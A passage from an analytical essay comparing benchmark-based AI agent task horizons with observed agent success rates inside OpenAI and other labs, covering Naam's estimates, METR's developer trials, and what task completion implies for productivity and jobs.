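The lowest rates are for building software, the kind of work that METR's suite mostly tests, so the low scores are harder to attribute to work outside software. An agent that does well on self-contained software tasks can still fail often on a company's own systems, perhaps because new code there has to fit a large body of existing code.

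OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what staff delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose agents always complete 75% of monitoring tasks and technical questions and 17% of everything else. If those two kinds of request grow from 10% of the total in March to 50% in October, the overall completion rate rises from 23% to 46% even though the agents haven't improved.

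A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one may well have happened. OpenAI reported that agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code in January, and that by August people were using them notably more for technical help and to monitor runs. Agents now succeed most often at those two kinds of work.

Staff have also been delegating more ambitious work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour task is harder if its goal is vague. We can't tell from the published rates which of the two effects is larger. OpenAI could find out by giving its October agents the requests that staff made in March.

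### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario, in which AI would by now complete tasks that take people months, overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

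Naam estimated the newest models' benchmark horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not by running METR's tasks on them. He used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The conversion adds some uncertainty, but the gap doesn't depend on it. Claude Mythos Preview had a measured 80% horizon of about four hours early in the year, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google.

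He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't confirm this. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) supports his broader view that benchmarks exaggerate what agents contribute. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, and concludes that agents are automating some components of the work but humans remain involved.

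### Checking the 16 minutes

OpenAI's success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours allow a rough check. The geometric means of these ranges are 170 and 339 minutes. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two rates for each month, gives the task length for any other success rate.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
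| 35% | 94 minutes | 339 minutes | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | Over a year and a half |

The curve for October gives 16 minutes at 80% success, the same as Naam's figure. The exact match is a coincidence, because Naam raised his figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, so his unadjusted figure must be shorter. The 16 minutes is also an extrapolation from much longer tasks. If the two October rates were each off by one percentage point in opposite directions, the result could be anywhere from nine to 25 minutes. But even 25 minutes is about a twentieth of the benchmark-based estimate, so the check supports Naam's claim about the size of the gap.

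It gives much less support to his claim that the gap is widening. The March horizon for 80% success could be anywhere from six to 21 minutes, so these rates can't show how fast that horizon grew. They are more informative about horizons at lower success rates. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, as on METR's latest chart, grows almost fourfold in seven months. OpenAI's horizon grew about 3.6-fold at 35% success and 2.6-fold at 50%. On hard tasks that agents often fail, progress inside the company has almost kept up with the benchmark.

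If the 80% horizon really has grown slowly, agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. Such an agent can help a researcher who checks the results and discards the failures, but not an employer who wants it to handle the accounts unsupervised.

### What could explain the gap

Some of the requests may have been ambiguous or impossible. If agents could complete 80% of clear tasks that take nearly nine hours, they should complete at least 80% of clear tasks that take four to eight. They completed 35% of the requests in that range, so about 56% of those requests would have to have been hopeless. That is hard to believe, because researchers write requests to get results they want. A smaller share is plausible, and if 15% of all requests were hopeless, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 34 minutes instead of 16. OpenAI's data therefore come close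 to settling this objection, because excluding bad requests could double Naam's figure but could hardly raise it 33-fold, to nearly nine hours.

It is unclear from the data whether insiders are simply faster than the contractors METR times. The leading models have a 50% horizon of about one working week on METR's tasks, which is 18 times the 133 minutes at OpenAI. If OpenAI's estimates are for insiders who work ten times as fast as the contractors, the top of the range Naam reports, the horizon on METR's tasks is still longer, by a factor of less than two at 50% success and a little over three at 80%. The speed difference is probably smaller on tasks this long.

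OpenAI could test this by timing new hires on a sample of the same tasks. Whatever the result, 16 minutes is the relevant figure for an employer who wants to replace an insider.

Errors in the estimated times can also lower the 80% horizon while hardly moving the 50% horizon. If some tasks in the short group really take hours and some in the long group take minutes, the two groups' success rates look more alike than they should, which flattens the fitted curve. With the same 50% horizon and a slope typical of METR's curves, agents at OpenAI would have an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. None of these explanations explains the whole gap alone, but together they might account for most of it.

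Even so, Naam's main point holds. A forecaster who takes an 80% horizon of nine hours to mean that agents can reliably take over nine-hour office tasks will be wrong by a wide margin. His data are less useful for predicting when that will change, because success rates on long tasks have been rising quickly.

### When delegating saves time

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save its user time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and she needs 15 minutes to write the request for the agent and 20 to check the result. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. At October's success rate of 46%, she spends 132 minutes on average instead of 180. At March's rate of 23%, half of October's, she would spend 174 minutes, so the agent would hardly have been worth using.

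The saving depends on how long she takes to check whether the agent succeeded. If checking takes an hour instead of 20 minutes, she is back to 172 minutes even in October. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents seem to have finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Some researchers complained about "AI slop", poor output that needs close review before anyone builds on it.

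OpenAI's researchers can save more time by running several agents at once. In October, each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. At busy times, two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. The median researcher's daily use would cost a customer $2,400. These figures measure how much the researchers use agents, and they would be just as high if much of the agents' work were discarded.

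OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the 12-fold gain some of Anthropic's staff reported, which suggests that such answers depend heavily on the question.

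In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae. But the choice was hypothetical, the researchers build the models, and developers have been badly wrong before about how much models help them.

### METR's trials with developers

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known test of whether AI speeds up software developers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

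The trial is no longer a good measure of AI, because the models were much weaker than today's and the developers knew their own code unusually well. Its lesson about self-reports still applies, including to surveys like OpenAI's.

METR's 2026 follow-up measured a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times for developers using newer models, but this was probably too low because developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that others declined to take part because they expected AI to speed up their work.

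This can badly bias the result. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, so AI makes him 2.8 times as fast. If he withholds the two long tasks, the study finds no speed-up. Random assignment doesn't help, because METR can only randomise the tasks that developers submit.

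Time per task is also a misleading measure when developers run several agents at once. A developer who supervises four agents may take longer to finish each task and still finish far more in a week. METR now considers its old study design unreliable and is exploring other methods, such as using software to analyse coding agents' transcripts. The experiment that would best correct for developers' overconfidence has become hard to run because so many of them no longer want to work without AI.

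### More code than finished software

Studies of output don't require people to give up AI. Two such studies from 2026, one by He and colleagues and the other by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that developers using AI produced more code, but releases of finished software rose by less.

One would expect this difference if writing code is only part of making a release. Suppose coding takes 30% of the work, and testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take the rest. If AI makes coding five times as fast and changes nothing else, the work per release falls by 24%, and the same team can make 32% more releases. Even instant coding would raise the number of releases by only 43%.

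OpenAI expects the same thing in its own research. As agents take over some tasks, the hardest ones to automate will take up a larger share of people's time and limit the overall pace. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI measured an improvement of 14 points a year among leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% faster at face value, and the two figures aren't fully comparable because OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version of the index.

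This doesn't prove that the agents contributed little. Most of the growth in their use came after May, and the models they helped build may not have been finished in time to affect the index. Still, success on delegated tasks doubled in seven months with no comparable jump in what the research produced. METR found much faster progress at Anthropic, which might mean that agents help more there, or only that the two companies' data measure different things.

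### From tasks to jobs

An agent could complete most of the tasks in a job and still be unable to do the job. Suppose that closing a small firm's books each month takes 20 separate tasks, and that an agent has a 79% chance of completing each one correctly, the best rate in OpenAI's data. If the errors are independent, the agent will complete all 20 correctly less than 1% of the time. The owner would still need someone who understands all the books to find the mistakes, of which there would be about four in an average month.

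At OpenAI, people still decide which tasks to take on. Very little of what agents write is high-level planning. Researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and said models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

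Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to Infobae, Claude leads a task when it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share was 26% in August, and none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without people.

In OpenAI's records, agents came closest to replacing people in technical support. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Agents took over one of that team's duties, and the team spent the time improving its systems. OpenAI also found fewer requests in one of its main internal channels for technical help, and doesn't believe they moved to another channel run by people.

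Agents could reduce employment even if none can do a whole job unaided. If each person becomes 1.7 times as productive and the amount of work stays fixed, an employer needs about 40% fewer people. In research, though, the amount of work isn't fixed. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved into the area and partly because the company hired more.
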